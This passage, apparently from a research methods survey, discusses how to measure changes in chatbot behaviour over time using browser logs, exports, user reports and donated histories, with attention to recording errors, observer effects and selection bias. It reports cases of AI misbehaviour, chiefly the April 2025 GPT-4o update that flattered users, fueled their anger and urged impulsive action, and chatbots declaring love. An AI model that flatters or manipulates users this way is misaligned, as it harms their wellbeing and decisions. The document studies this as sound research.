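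One conversation a week is too little to follow most individuals, so the panel is less useful for studying context accumulation. The heaviest users are the most valuable for that purpose, but analysts may remove them. Fishkin (2026), in *We Analyzed 118,000 ChatGPT Prompts from 12,000+ Users to Answer*, studied 12,321 people on Verso's panel and excluded 131 heavy users who had written 21% of the prompts. Excluding them is reasonable when describing what a typical American asks, but a study of memory should analyze heavy users separately.

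### Phones and voice

A browser extension cannot record conversations in a phone app, including spoken ones, and some of BITE's eight participants reported using chatbots on their phones. If people move their personal conversations from laptop to phone, they will appear in the log to have lost interest in personal subjects.

The missing chats also affect the ones the extension records. The diver might mention a shoulder injury to ChatGPT on her phone. A week later, on her laptop, ChatGPT might advise her against carrying heavy equipment. Researchers reading the log would see it become more cautious for no apparent reason, because the log wouldn't include the phone conversation it was drawing on.

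An export fills many of the gaps in the log, because it includes saved chats from every device. Researchers can match the two and calculate the share of conversations that appear only in the export. If that share rises from 20% to 50% over six months, they should not treat the log as a stable sample of the person's use. They should make this comparison during the study, while panel members can still explain the gaps, and again at the end.

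### When the recorder breaks

Website redesigns are a routine problem for logging tools. The version history of the Northeastern University extension lists fixes to its recording of ChatGPT and Gemini. According to He and colleagues, SearchLog will also need an update whenever a search engine changes its layout.

A recorder that fails partially is more dangerous than one that stops completely, because the data still look normal. *Safety Nudges* limits each message to 4,000 characters, which is sensible for a tool that only has to check recent context. In a drift study, the same limit could create a false trend. Suppose 60% of ChatGPT's replies end with an offer of further help, whatever their length. If 10% of replies exceed the limit and lose their endings, only 54% of the recorded replies will include an offer. If replies then get longer and 40% exceed the limit, the figure will fall to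 36%. The company would seem to have cut back on these offers when it had only made the replies longer.

An extension can also save only part of a reply if it mistakes a pause for the end. Newer models might pause more often, so this error could start on the day of a release and look like a change the provider made to the chatbot's behavior.

The most direct way to check the log is with test accounts. Every day, a team member sends a few messages from them with the extension running, copies the replies by hand and compares them with the log. SearchLog includes a trial function that simulates a session before data collection begins, but a study lasting months has to repeat such tests. Researchers should also save the original pages from the test accounts so that, if the extension extracts the text incorrectly, they can correct its instructions and extract the text again.

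When members' data changes suddenly, the team can check measures unrelated to the behavior under study. A fall in flattery is more likely to be a recording error if the average reply also became 30% shorter that day, or if many messages suddenly had no reply. The team can also compare browsers. A change that appears in Chrome but not in Firefox probably comes from the recorder, although the company could be testing a new version on only some users. If the change also appears in members' exports, the recorder did not cause it.

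The browser can interrupt recording. Chrome shuts down the background part of an extension when it is idle, so GESIS Surf sends itself a regular signal to stay active. If the extension can no longer identify the tab or window where an event happened, it discards the event and logs an error. Researchers should plot these errors by date, because an increase means the data are becoming less complete.

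### When members leave or pause

Panel members can usually leave whenever they like. *Exposed* (2025) used YouGov's browsing panel, whose members can pause or uninstall the software at any time. To keep them, YouGov gives 2,000 points for joining and 1,000 more for a full month of activity.

When people leave a panel, they can create a trend in the results even if nothing changes for any individual. Suppose a panel has 1,000 people. Half use a chatbot for work and get flattery in 10% of replies, and half use it for company and get flattery in 30%. If everyone counts equally, the average is 20%. If 300 of the work users leave, the average rises to about 24%. Researchers can repeat the analysis using only people who stayed throughout, which removes the false trend in this example. They can also compare the first month of data from those who left and those who stayed, to see whether the two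 groups differed from the start.

Pauses are harder to handle because people may pause the recorder before their most private conversations. The extension can record when a pause began and ended without saving the conversation. If pauses become more common, a decline in recorded conversations about health or relationships may mean that people are hiding more of them.

A week without data is also ambiguous, because the panel member may have uninstalled the extension, gone on vacation or switched to a phone, or the recorder may have broken. A short daily message from the extension, confirming that it is installed and can read a test page, would distinguish some of these cases. If the messages arrive but no chats are recorded, the member has probably stopped using the chatbot in that browser. If the messages stop too, the team can ask the member what happened.

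### Do people behave differently when someone is recording?

WildChat is often part of this discussion. It is a collection of conversations from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their chats, so the users knew about the recording. Karnam and colleagues argue that this knowledge may have changed their behavior, which is called an observer effect. They compared WildChat with InVivoGPT, whose donors had their conversations before anyone asked for them. Only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million users had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, the minimum for InVivoGPT. The comparison used 300 of them, chosen at random:

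| Average | Heavy WildChat users | InVivoGPT donors |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per person | 418 | 461 |
| Turns per conversation | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Length of a conversation | 0.4 hours | 16.6 hours |
| Period of activity | 333 days | 714 days |

The large difference in turns does not show an observer effect, because the services also differed. WildChat sent messages to OpenAI's models through the API, so it probably lacked ChatGPT's memory and may have used a different system prompt. ChatGPT's offers of further help could have encouraged longer conversations. The 16.6 hours almost certainly include long breaks when people left a chat and came back, and returning to one may have been harder on WildChat.

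The users were also different. People who seek out a free third-party service may want a quick answer from a model they would otherwise have to pay for, and some may have sent messages automatically. An observer effect might not shorten conversations, since a cautious person could avoid certain subjects and talk at length about everything else. The comparison is a good reason not to treat WildChat as a record of ordinary ChatGPT use, but it can't be used to determine how much the recording affected the conversations.

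BITE provides a little evidence of how taking part in a study affects people using their normal accounts. One participant wrote that it "made me more aware of my AI use", and another became more skeptical of the chatbot's praise after answering repeated questions about it. But BITE interrupted people to ask for ratings and had them fill in a daily diary, so a silent recorder would probably affect them less.

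A randomized study could measure the effect of recording directly. Researchers would recruit people who already use ChatGPT and have half of them install a recorder immediately and the other half three months later. Everyone would donate an export just before the second group installs the recorder. The exports would cover the same service, dates and kind of user, so a difference between the groups would mostly come from the recorder. People could still delete chats before exporting them, but researchers could count the deletions in the recorded group by comparing the exports with the logs.

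Such a study would have to be large because conversations vary so much in length. Conversations in InVivoGPT averaged 6.0 turns, with a standard deviation of 17.8. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in that average, researchers would need about 14,000 conversations in each group, and more to account for the similarity between one person's conversations. The share of conversations about health or relationships might be a better measure, since people are most likely to avoid those subjects.

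An observer effect that fades is a bigger problem for research on drift than a constant one. If members are always a little guarded, comparing their later chats with their earlier ones removes much of the problem. But if they are careful for the first few weeks and then forget about the recorder, their messages will become more personal, and the chatbot's replies may become warmer as a result. Researchers can reduce this error by leaving out each person's first month. They can also have people join at different times, because a change that always comes a few weeks after installation, whatever the date, is unlikely to come from the company.

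## Users' own reports of change

Logs and exports contain a chatbot's replies, but they rarely show whether anyone noticed a difference. Users can report that directly, and in several cases their complaints led companies to faults that internal tests had missed. However, a person who says a chatbot has changed is usually comparing its current replies with her memory of earlier ones.

### The main kinds of report

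| Kind of report | What the user has to remember | What researchers can date |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated survey | Her general impression of recent weeks | A change between two rounds |
| Diary | That day's chats | The day she noticed a change |
| Interview | Months or years of use | The order of events, and sometimes a date |
| Complaint or incident report | One event, usually recent | The filing date, and often the event |
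| Forum post | A recent event or a vague impression | The posting date, but rarely the start of the change |
| In-app rating | The reply on the screen | The exact reply |

How much a survey relies on memory depends on the wording. If researchers ask in June whether ChatGPT has become colder since January, people have to recall replies from five months earlier. Researchers could instead ask every month how warm that week's replies were, on a scale from 1 to 5, and compare the ratings. This still assumes that people use the scale in the same way throughout. Someone who gets used to warm replies might rate a reply 5 in January and an identical one 3 in June.

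Diaries reduce the delay between a chat and the user's report of it to hours, but keeping one can make people pay more attention to the chatbot, as it did for one participant in the BITE study. Interviews rely the most on memory, though an interviewer can get more accurate dates by asking the person to open her chat history and find the first reply that seemed different. In-app ratings rely very little on memory, but the company holds them, and outsiders see them only if users donate them.

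### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a timeline for one change that users noticed. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had shown that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

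The company's findings supported the complaints about flattery. The company also found that the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

None of the tests that OpenAI ran before release specifically measured sycophancy. Its other tests of behavior generally looked good, and in an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

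User feedback probably also contributed to the problem. The update's training rewarded replies partly according to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favor agreeable answers. A rating shows whether someone liked a single reply, but flattery that is pleasant once may be irritating or harmful after a hundred replies. Rising approval in donated ratings is therefore not evidence that a chatbot has become less flattering.

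Internal monitoring is better at catching changes in things a company already counts. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model after less than a week because automated tools had detected more content flags, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*.

### Claude's decline in August and September 2025

The infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude in 2025 took much longer to identify. The first appeared on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for longer conversations. Anthropic's report on the bugs, McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), puts the initial share at about 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs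 behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

Two more bugs had started by then. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the other could exclude the most probable next token from Claude's options.

Complaints spiked on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the traffic change, which had seemed routine. The company confirmed two bugs on September 9 in a status-page log, *Model output quality* (2025), 35 days after the first bug appeared and 11 days after the spike. The full explanation followed on September 17.

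Users were right that Claude had got worse, but their reports did not point to a single cause because the bugs had different symptoms and affected different models. Once the routing error had sent a user's request to the wrong server, that user's later messages would probably go there too. One person could therefore get a long run of poor replies while a colleague noticed nothing, and both would be describing Claude accurately. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

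Willison's *Anthropic* (2025) quotes two reasons Anthropic gave for the delay. Its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and could still complete the task. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. The company denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load, a claim outsiders cannot check from users' reports.

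### GPT-5's colder tone in August 2025

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without a transition period. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) describes many unhappy users on Reddit. One wrote that they relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and that GPT-5 felt different enough to affect their work.

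The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced that subscribers to the paid Plus plan could keep GPT-4o. He also said the system for choosing between models had broken for part of August 7, so GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber". A complaint from that day that GPT-5 was worse could therefore refer to this brief fault or to a lasting difference in tone. Complaints about tone that continued after the repair are better evidence about the model.

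By August 12, all paying users had GPT-4o back. OpenAI later explained that some had wanted more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". In November it released GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes the model's most-used version as "now warmer".

That response shows that OpenAI accepted the complaint, but it does not measure how much colder GPT-5 was. The Princeton audit provides some independent evidence, since GPT-5 scored less than half as high as GPT-4o for sycophancy in the chat interface. Excessive praise is not the same as warmth, but users who enjoyed the praise may have experienced its absence as coldness.

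According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's traits, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. In a March 2026 release note, OpenAI acknowledged that problems with tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks".

### Claude Code in spring 2026

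On April 14, 2026, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported complaints about Claude's performance. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes:

| Date introduced | Change | Effect | Date reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | April 7 |
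| March 26 | A bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive | April 10 |
| April 16 | A system prompt instruction to write less | Worse programming | April 20 |

Anthropic had begun investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product initially reproduced the problems. The third change had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

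Outside researchers could easily have missed these problems too. The changes did not affect the API, so a monthly API test would have found nothing. The bug from March 26 began only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. A user returning from a break that long would have triggered it, but a scripted audit that sent all its messages in quick succession would have missed it.

These cases suggest that users' reports lead to an answer fastest when a change reaches everyone at once. OpenAI was withdrawing the GPT-4o update four days after starting to release it. Anthropic's bugs affected different groups at different times, and the company took weeks to sort out the complaints.

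### When measurement does not confirm a decline

In September and October 2025, a growing number of users said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had got worse. OpenAI assigned engineers to investigate full time for a week. The Codex team reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) that it had found no large fault that would explain a steady decline. Tests of successive versions of the software, recent prompt changes and the web search feature showed no loss of quality.

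They did find several smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. A bug that could make Codex switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

Some of the decline may have come from how people used Codex. When a conversation nearly fills the model's context, Codex summarizes it and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. A growing share of sessions used compaction, and tests confirmed that performance fell with each additional round in a session. Users had also connected more external tools, and OpenAI recommended simpler setups for the best results. Users could therefore have got worse results even if the model had not changed.

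User reports and measurements can seem to conflict even when both are correct. Codex users said that tasks took much longer, but OpenAI's figures showed that response times had improved. In a few of the sessions that users submitted, Codex was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, so a task could take longer overall even if each response arrived quickly.

The investigation makes a large, general decline less likely, but it doesn't rule one out. OpenAI was examining its own product, and Anthropic's tests had also initially failed to reproduce a real decline.

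Several things can make people report a decline when a chatbot has not changed:

- **Chance:** Suppose a coding agent fails at one task in ten, and a user gives it 20 tasks a week. She would expect two failures, but in about 4% of weeks she would get five or more. Among a million such users, about 43,000 would have a week that bad, every week.
- **Early luck:** People who adopt a new model after a few impressive results will tend to get more ordinary results later. This could explain some of the "honeymoon phase" that a user describes in *Need to have serious discussion with the $200/month plan*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.
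- **Higher expectations:** The same user had started using a newer Claude model to correct GPT-5.5's mistakes. GPT-5.5 may have seemed worse partly because there was now something better to compare it with.
- **Harder tasks:** People who succeed with simple requests often move on to more difficult ones.
- **Rumor:** After reading that a chatbot has got worse, people may look for mistakes they would previously have ignored.

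Rumor makes it hard to interpret the number of complaints, because a hundred posts may all stem from one popular thread. Companies can also raise the number themselves. At the start of the Codex investigation, OpenAI improved its feedback command and encouraged people to use it. The team was soon sorting more than 100 issues a day, but that figure could not be fairly compared with earlier counts.

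### How well self-reports match logs

People's accounts of their own media use are often inaccurate. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) combined the results of earlier studies that had compared people's own estimates with logs, and found only a moderate correlation between the two.

*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared survey answers with donated ChatGPT histories. The survey had 93 respondents, and the main comparison used 24 of them, all in the donor group, and 24 donated histories. Voncken did not link anyone's answers to their own history, so the thesis compares groups rather than individuals.

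The survey and log groups used ChatGPT a similar amount. Sessions per day and minutes per session overlapped, and the survey group reported only about 2.5 more sessions a week than the logs showed. The groups differed most in what they wrote. The share of people whose typical message was a paragraph was about 54 percentage points higher in the survey than in the logs, while the share who typically wrote one line was about 42 points lower. The median number of kinds of task was four in the logs and two in the survey. Survey respondents were especially likely to leave out programming and translation.

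With 24 in each group, a difference between two percentages can have a margin of error of up to about 28 points. The differences in message length are too large for chance alone to explain. The agreement on how much people used ChatGPT is less certain, because a moderate difference might not show up in groups this small. Group averages can also match even when individual reports are wrong, if some people report too much and others too little.

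A constant error would not necessarily hide a trend. If someone always reports 10 sessions a week when she has 8, her reports still correctly show that her use has not changed. The error matters more if it changes over time, for example because she starts sending many short messages that she doesn't remember.

The errors about message length are more troubling for research on drift. A user who complains that ChatGPT has changed may add that she still asks for things in the same way, which would rule out a change in her own behavior. But the Delft survey and the logs differed most on the wording of messages, so researchers should check her statement against her old messages whenever she is willing to share them.

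Neither study compared users' memories of a chatbot's replies with the replies themselves. Researchers could do this with a logging panel by asking members each month how often the chatbot had flattered them or refused a request, then counting those replies in the log.

### What only users can supply

Logs cannot show what a reply meant to the person who received it. Willison, who used ChatGPT mainly for research and programming, wrote that he would not know how to test for emotional nuance. Some people used GPT-4o mainly for that nuance. One user quoted by Fortune (2026) wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o "made me feel it".

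People can also value the same behavior differently. In April 2025, users complained that GPT-4o flattered them too much, and in August, users complained that they missed its warmth. The complaints may have come from different people, or from people who wanted warmth without constant praise. A study that counted compliments would use the same measure for both complaints, although users wanted fewer compliments in April and may have wanted more in August.

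Users are also often the only source for what happened after a conversation. A transcript may show that ChatGPT told someone to quit her job, but not whether she did. Even the histories of 19 people who reported harm, described earlier, cannot show the full effects on their work or families. An interviewer can ask about these effects and, with permission, check the dates against emails, receipts or a friend's account. It is still hard to establish that the chatbot caused a decision such as quitting, since the user may have been considering it for months.

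Reports like these can show that a kind of harm exists and give researchers something to measure, but they can't show how common the harm is, because affected people are more likely to come forward.

### Turning a report into a testable claim

User reports help companies most when the companies can reproduce the problem. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, someone replied asking the user to reproduce the problem in a new Codex chat and send the session's identifier. Engineers can use an identifier to trace a conversation to the hardware that ran it. Anthropic said that users who submitted feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples online helped it find the causes of Claude Code's decline.

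Outside researchers have no access to the company's records, so they need more information from the user. Suppose a user says that ChatGPT has become colder since January. The researchers should record her model, plan, device and memory settings, and find the earliest chat in which she noticed the difference. They also have to define "colder" as something they can count, such as the share of replies to bad news that give advice without expressing sympathy.

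Her own examples cannot test the claim, because she picked them for being cold. The researchers should instead compare all of ChatGPT's replies to bad news in January with all of those in June. If there is a difference, they can send her January messages again, both from a fresh account and from her own:

| Cause | Replies to the fresh account | Replies to her own account |
|---|---|---|
| Provider change | Colder than in January | Colder than in January |
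| Context accumulation | As warm as in January | Colder than in January |
| User change | As warm as in January | As warm as in January; only her newer messages get colder replies |

There may be more than one cause, and some of the January replies may have drawn on memories ChatGPT had already stored. Each January message also has only one original reply, which could have been unusually warm by chance. The researchers therefore need many messages and should decide before the test how large a difference would count as support for her claim.

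Intermittent faults are harder to reproduce. If a bug affects 16% of requests, as Claude's routing error did in its worst hour, five attempts have a 42% chance of missing it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 18 attempts, or about 370 at the initial rate of 0.8%. These figures assume the attempts are independent, but the routing error tended to persist for the same user from one message to the next. Repeated attempts from one account might all hit the fault or all miss it, so several people should try the same message from separate accounts.

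## Who takes part, and how that distorts the result

People who donate their chats or let researchers record them are not typical of a chatbot's users, and neither are people who complain about it. If volunteers differ from other users in a way related to the behavior under study, selection bias will make the result wrong, however many volunteers there are.

### How large the error gets

Suppose each user has some probability *p* of donating, which is her willingness. Let *y* be 1 if a chatbot has ever declared love for her and 0 if it hasn't. Users with a higher *p* are more common among donors, so the expected share of donors with the behavior is roughly the average of *p* × *y* divided by the average of *p*. The error is that share minus the true share:

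error = average(*p* × *y*) / average(*p*) − average(*y*)

Putting both terms over the same denominator leaves average(*p* × *y*) − average(*p*) × average(*y*) on top. That is the covariance of willingness and behavior, which is positive if people who have seen the behavior are more willing to donate:

error = covariance(*p*, *y*) / average(*p*)

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact version, in which *p* is 1 for people who took part and 0 for everyone else.

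For example, suppose 10% of users have seen the behavior, and 5% of those who have would donate their histories, compared with 1% of other users. Among 10,000 users, the 1,000 who have seen it supply 50 donors and the other 9,000 supply 90. The behavior then appears in 50 of the 140 donated histories, or 36%. In the formula, the covariance is 0.0036 and the average willingness is 0.014, so the error is 0.0036 / 0.014, or about 26 percentage points.

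Higher pay might raise the two donation rates to 50% and 10%. The study would have 1,400 donors instead of 140, but it would still find 36%, because the error depends only on the fivefold ratio between the rates.

Even a weak correlation between people's willingness to take part and their behavior can make a large sample much less accurate. Using a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part and reporting support for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be only as accurate as answers from about 400 people chosen at random. The Rutgers panel's size likewise reduces noise but not selection bias.

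### When a trend survives

A study of drift needs the change between two dates more than the level on either one. Suppose a team recruits new donors in January and again in June:

| Situation | True share | How many times as likely affected users are to donate | Share among donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10% | 5 | 36% |
| June, if the behavior has spread | 20% | 5 | 56% |
| June, if only news coverage has changed | 10% | 10 | 53% |

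In the second row, the donors correctly show a rise, but of 20 points instead of 10. The team can avoid this error by using odds, the share with the behavior divided by the share without it. The odds among donors are the odds among all users multiplied by the ratio in the third column. If that ratio stays at 5, it cancels when the team divides the later odds by the earlier odds. The true odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4 and the donors' odds from 5/9 to 5/4. Both rise by a factor of 2.25, so the donors give the correct change in log-odds, which is the logarithm of that factor.

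In the third row, the chatbot's behavior has not changed, but news stories about chatbots declaring love have made affected users more willing to share their chats. The result is almost the same as if the behavior had doubled. Researchers cannot tell the two situations apart from the donated chats alone, but they can calculate how much willingness would have to change to explain a result. To account for the whole of a rise from 36% to 56%, affected users' willingness to share, relative to other users', would have to grow by a factor of 2.25, whatever it was in January.

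Long histories have a different problem, because each person decides only once whether to donate all her months of chats. Suppose 10% of users see the behavior in any given month, and those who see it in June are five times as likely as other users to donate that month. If the behavior comes and goes at random, it will appear in 36% of the donors' June chats but only 10% of their January chats. The donors' histories will seem to get worse over time, although the chatbot has not changed. This risk is extreme for the histories of the 19 people who reported harm, since the harm had to come before the donation. Having people join at different times helps, as in a logging panel, because a rise caused by recruitment will always come just before each person joins.

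### Where people drop out

Donation rates typically do not exceed 25% when researchers ask for data at the end of a survey, according to Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues (2025), in *Can’t get enough data?* Three studies show where the others are lost. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used ChatGPT histories that Prolific members had donated for earlier research. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, asked American users of Character.AI for their chats. *Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults* (2025) asked for activity records from phones, and counted every stage:

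| Stage | ChatGPT histories | Character.AI chats | Phone activity records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the first questions | 4,600 | 2,836 | 2,086 |
| Eligible | 2,884 | 1,417 | 1,889 |
| Willing to donate | No figure | No figure | 606 |
| Started the process | No figure | No figure | 354 |
| Donated | 767 | 237 | 256 |
| Donors as a share of those eligible | 27% | 17% | 14% |

Most of the older adults dropped out when the researchers asked whether they were willing to donate. Of those who agreed, 42% never started, and 28% of those who started did not finish. Most losses can also come after people agree. In *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?* (Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues, 2024), about 80% of more than 900 German Facebook users were willing to donate, but only around a third of those willing succeeded.

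Different people drop out at different stages. Older adults who refused to take part mostly expected technical trouble or worried about privacy. People with privacy concerns may have the most sensitive conversations, so a study that loses them could underestimate how often such conversations occur. Technical trouble is more likely to exclude people with less computer experience. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this happened in their study, which required donors to install a browser extension and upload a file.

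*Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) describes a study in which TikTok users were less likely to complete a donation than users of YouTube, Facebook or Instagram. If chatbot users differ in the same way, comparing donated ChatGPT and Claude histories would also mean comparing different kinds of volunteers.

In-person help can prevent some of the technical failures. In a project described by ODISSEI, a Dutch research infrastructure, an assistant sat with students while they exported and donated their ChatGPT data. This took 30 to 60 minutes, and the students received a 15-euro gift card. In-person help doesn't solve the problem of students who refuse to come, and it works only where researchers and donors can meet.

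The Character.AI study has the best evidence on who donates companion chats, because 1,131 people completed the same survey before 237 of them donated. Donors reported lower well-being than nondonors and more willingness to tell chatbots personal things, and they had used Character.AI for longer. Single people had about 1.5 times the odds of donating, after adjustment for the other factors. According to the paper's text, donors used the app more intensively than nondonors, but its table shows they used it less intensively.

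People who confide in a chatbot give it more to store and more reasons to respond emotionally, so their histories would probably overstate how much its replies to a typical user drift as context accumulates.

Sehgal and colleagues found less sign of distortion at a later stage, when they asked the 767 ChatGPT donors for a second file and 425 sent one. Those 425 had held a median of 0.252 conversations a day, compared with 0.259 for those who did not respond, and the two groups differed little in age, gender, ethnicity or country. But all 767 had already donated once, so the comparison can't show whether donors differed from the 2,117 eligible people who had not donated.

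Recruiting on Prolific also affects what the histories contain. Of the 408 donors whose records Sehgal and colleagues could link, 68% had used ChatGPT to help with a paid study at least once, and 5% of the donors accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. A few donated histories may therefore be full of survey questions that most people would never ask a chatbot. Researchers studying ordinary use should look for and remove these questions.

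### Entry rules and people who quit

Researchers often exclude light users because a short history reveals little about change. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* excluded the 10% of donors who had sent the fewest messages (10 or fewer). Sehgal and colleagues accepted only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, which excluded 35% of those who answered the screening questions.

Such rules can hide the effects that researchers want to study. Suppose an update makes a chatbot flatter half of its 1,000 new users 20 percentage points more often and has no effect on the rest, so the average rise is 10 points. If half of the affected users dislike the flattery and quit within a month, only 250 affected and 500 unaffected users will reach 90 days, the minimum that InVivoGPT used. The average rise among them is less than 7 points. Any survey of the donors will also miss the people who reacted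 most strongly to the update.

A study that recruits only current users would miss someone who quit after two years, even though she would pass the 90-day test. Researchers could invite former users too and base eligibility on activity before the update, for example by requiring 30 conversations by the end of March. The study could then measure whether people stayed afterward instead of requiring it. It would still miss people who deleted their accounts and kept no export.

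Filters on conversations can be just as selective. *When Chatbots Accommodate* started with 553 donated companion chats and kept 145 after removing very short ones and roleplay unrelated to the user's real identity. It kept 47 of 57 Replika chats but only 98 of 496 from Character.AI. This filter makes sense for a study of vulnerable conversations, but the remaining chats represent a much narrower part of Character.AI's use than of Replika's.

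### Which conversations people share

The bias formula also applies to conversations, with *p* as the chance that a conversation reaches the researchers. If 10% of a donor's chats are intimate and she deletes half of those before donating, intimate chats will make up about 5% of her file. This error can act in the opposite direction from the bias in who volunteers, since people open enough to donate may still remove their most private chats. The Character.AI donors could choose which conversations to share and could remove sensitive passages.

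Publicly shared chats are even more selective. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive for the public links that people can create to show others a conversation. They collected 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. Of these, 102,740 were from ChatGPT and only 946 were from Claude.

Yan and colleagues argue that the collection avoids the observer effect because people usually decide to share a chat after it has happened. But they acknowledge that users probably share successful, interesting or novel conversations more often than routine or failed ones. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of the users' messages as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. In a separate analysis that used a judge model for scoring, the median ChatGPT conversation met all of the user's goals. If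 people mostly share successes, this would be the result even if the chatbot often failed in the conversations they didn't share.

Sharing habits can also change suddenly. During the week in April 2025 when ChatGPT became unusually flattering, users had a new reason to post its most extreme replies, so a collection of public links could exaggerate how much ChatGPT had changed. ShareChat is also unsuitable for studying context accumulation. It gives a count of users only for Perplexity, so researchers generally cannot follow one person's chats over time.

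### What the statistical remedies can fix

A probability sample gives everyone in a defined population a known chance of being invited. This prevents the most enthusiastic users from inviting themselves, but they can still be the only ones who accept. The older adults came from a probability sample, yet Keusch (2025) still found bias in health and physical activity when comparing donors with everyone surveyed. The main advantage of such a sample is that researchers know something about the people who refused. According to *Digital technologies and sampling*, GESIS recruited 800 people for one panel from a probability-based survey and another 1,768 through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Running the same analysis on both groups would show whether the recruitment method changes the result.

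Weighting counts donors from underrepresented groups more heavily. Suppose people under 30 make up 60% of donors but only 40% of users, and they get flattery in 30% of replies, while older people get it in 10%. The unweighted average is 22%, and weighting by age lowers it to 18%. *Selection Bias in Web Surveys* (Bethlehem, 2010) examines this and other corrections for samples that people choose to join.

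Weighting by age works only if donors under 30 resemble other users under 30. If young people who confide in chatbots donate more often, the 30% figure is too high, and weighting by age does not fix the error. This is a realistic concern because in the Character.AI results, self-disclosure predicted donation even after adjustment for age, gender and relationship status. Researchers could also weight by self-disclosure, but only if they had asked nondonors about it.

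Weighting also increases noise. If 30 of 300 donors each count five times as much as the others, the full sample carries about as much information as 173 equally weighted people. Weighting also cannot represent a group with no donors. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) suggests giving infrequent users more weight in analyses of chat logs, but it also recommends working directly with people who do not use chatbots, since logs contain nothing from them.

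Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman selection model, which jointly estimates who donates and what their chats contain, and uses any remaining correlation between the two to correct the results. This can in principle account for unmeasured traits, but it relies on assumptions about how those traits are distributed. It works best when something affects donation without affecting the chats, such as a randomly assigned payment. The published equation for donation includes age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform, but not self-disclosure or well-being, although both predicted donation.

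Researchers can report bounds instead of choosing a single correction. Suppose they invite a random sample of users, 27% donate, and 36% of those donors have seen the behavior. The true share is about 10% if no one else has seen it and about 83% if everyone else has. This range is safe but too wide to be very useful. Assuming that affected users are between 2 and 10 times as likely to donate as other users narrows it to between 5% and 22%, but the narrower range is reliable only if that assumption is correct.

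Following up with people who refuse to take part or leave the study can make assumptions about them less arbitrary. Researchers could offer a random half of the refusers a larger payment, or ask all of them two short questions about the behavior being studied. If the people who donate only after a second request resemble the first donors, large selection bias becomes less likely, though people who refuse every request could still be different.

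### Checking donors against the company's totals

OpenAI can sample messages from far more people than any outside team can. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, released monthly statistics for anyone to reuse, which a language model produced by sorting a million messages a month from adults on individual plans. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports these changes, among others:

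| Share of all messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, math and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| From users with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% |

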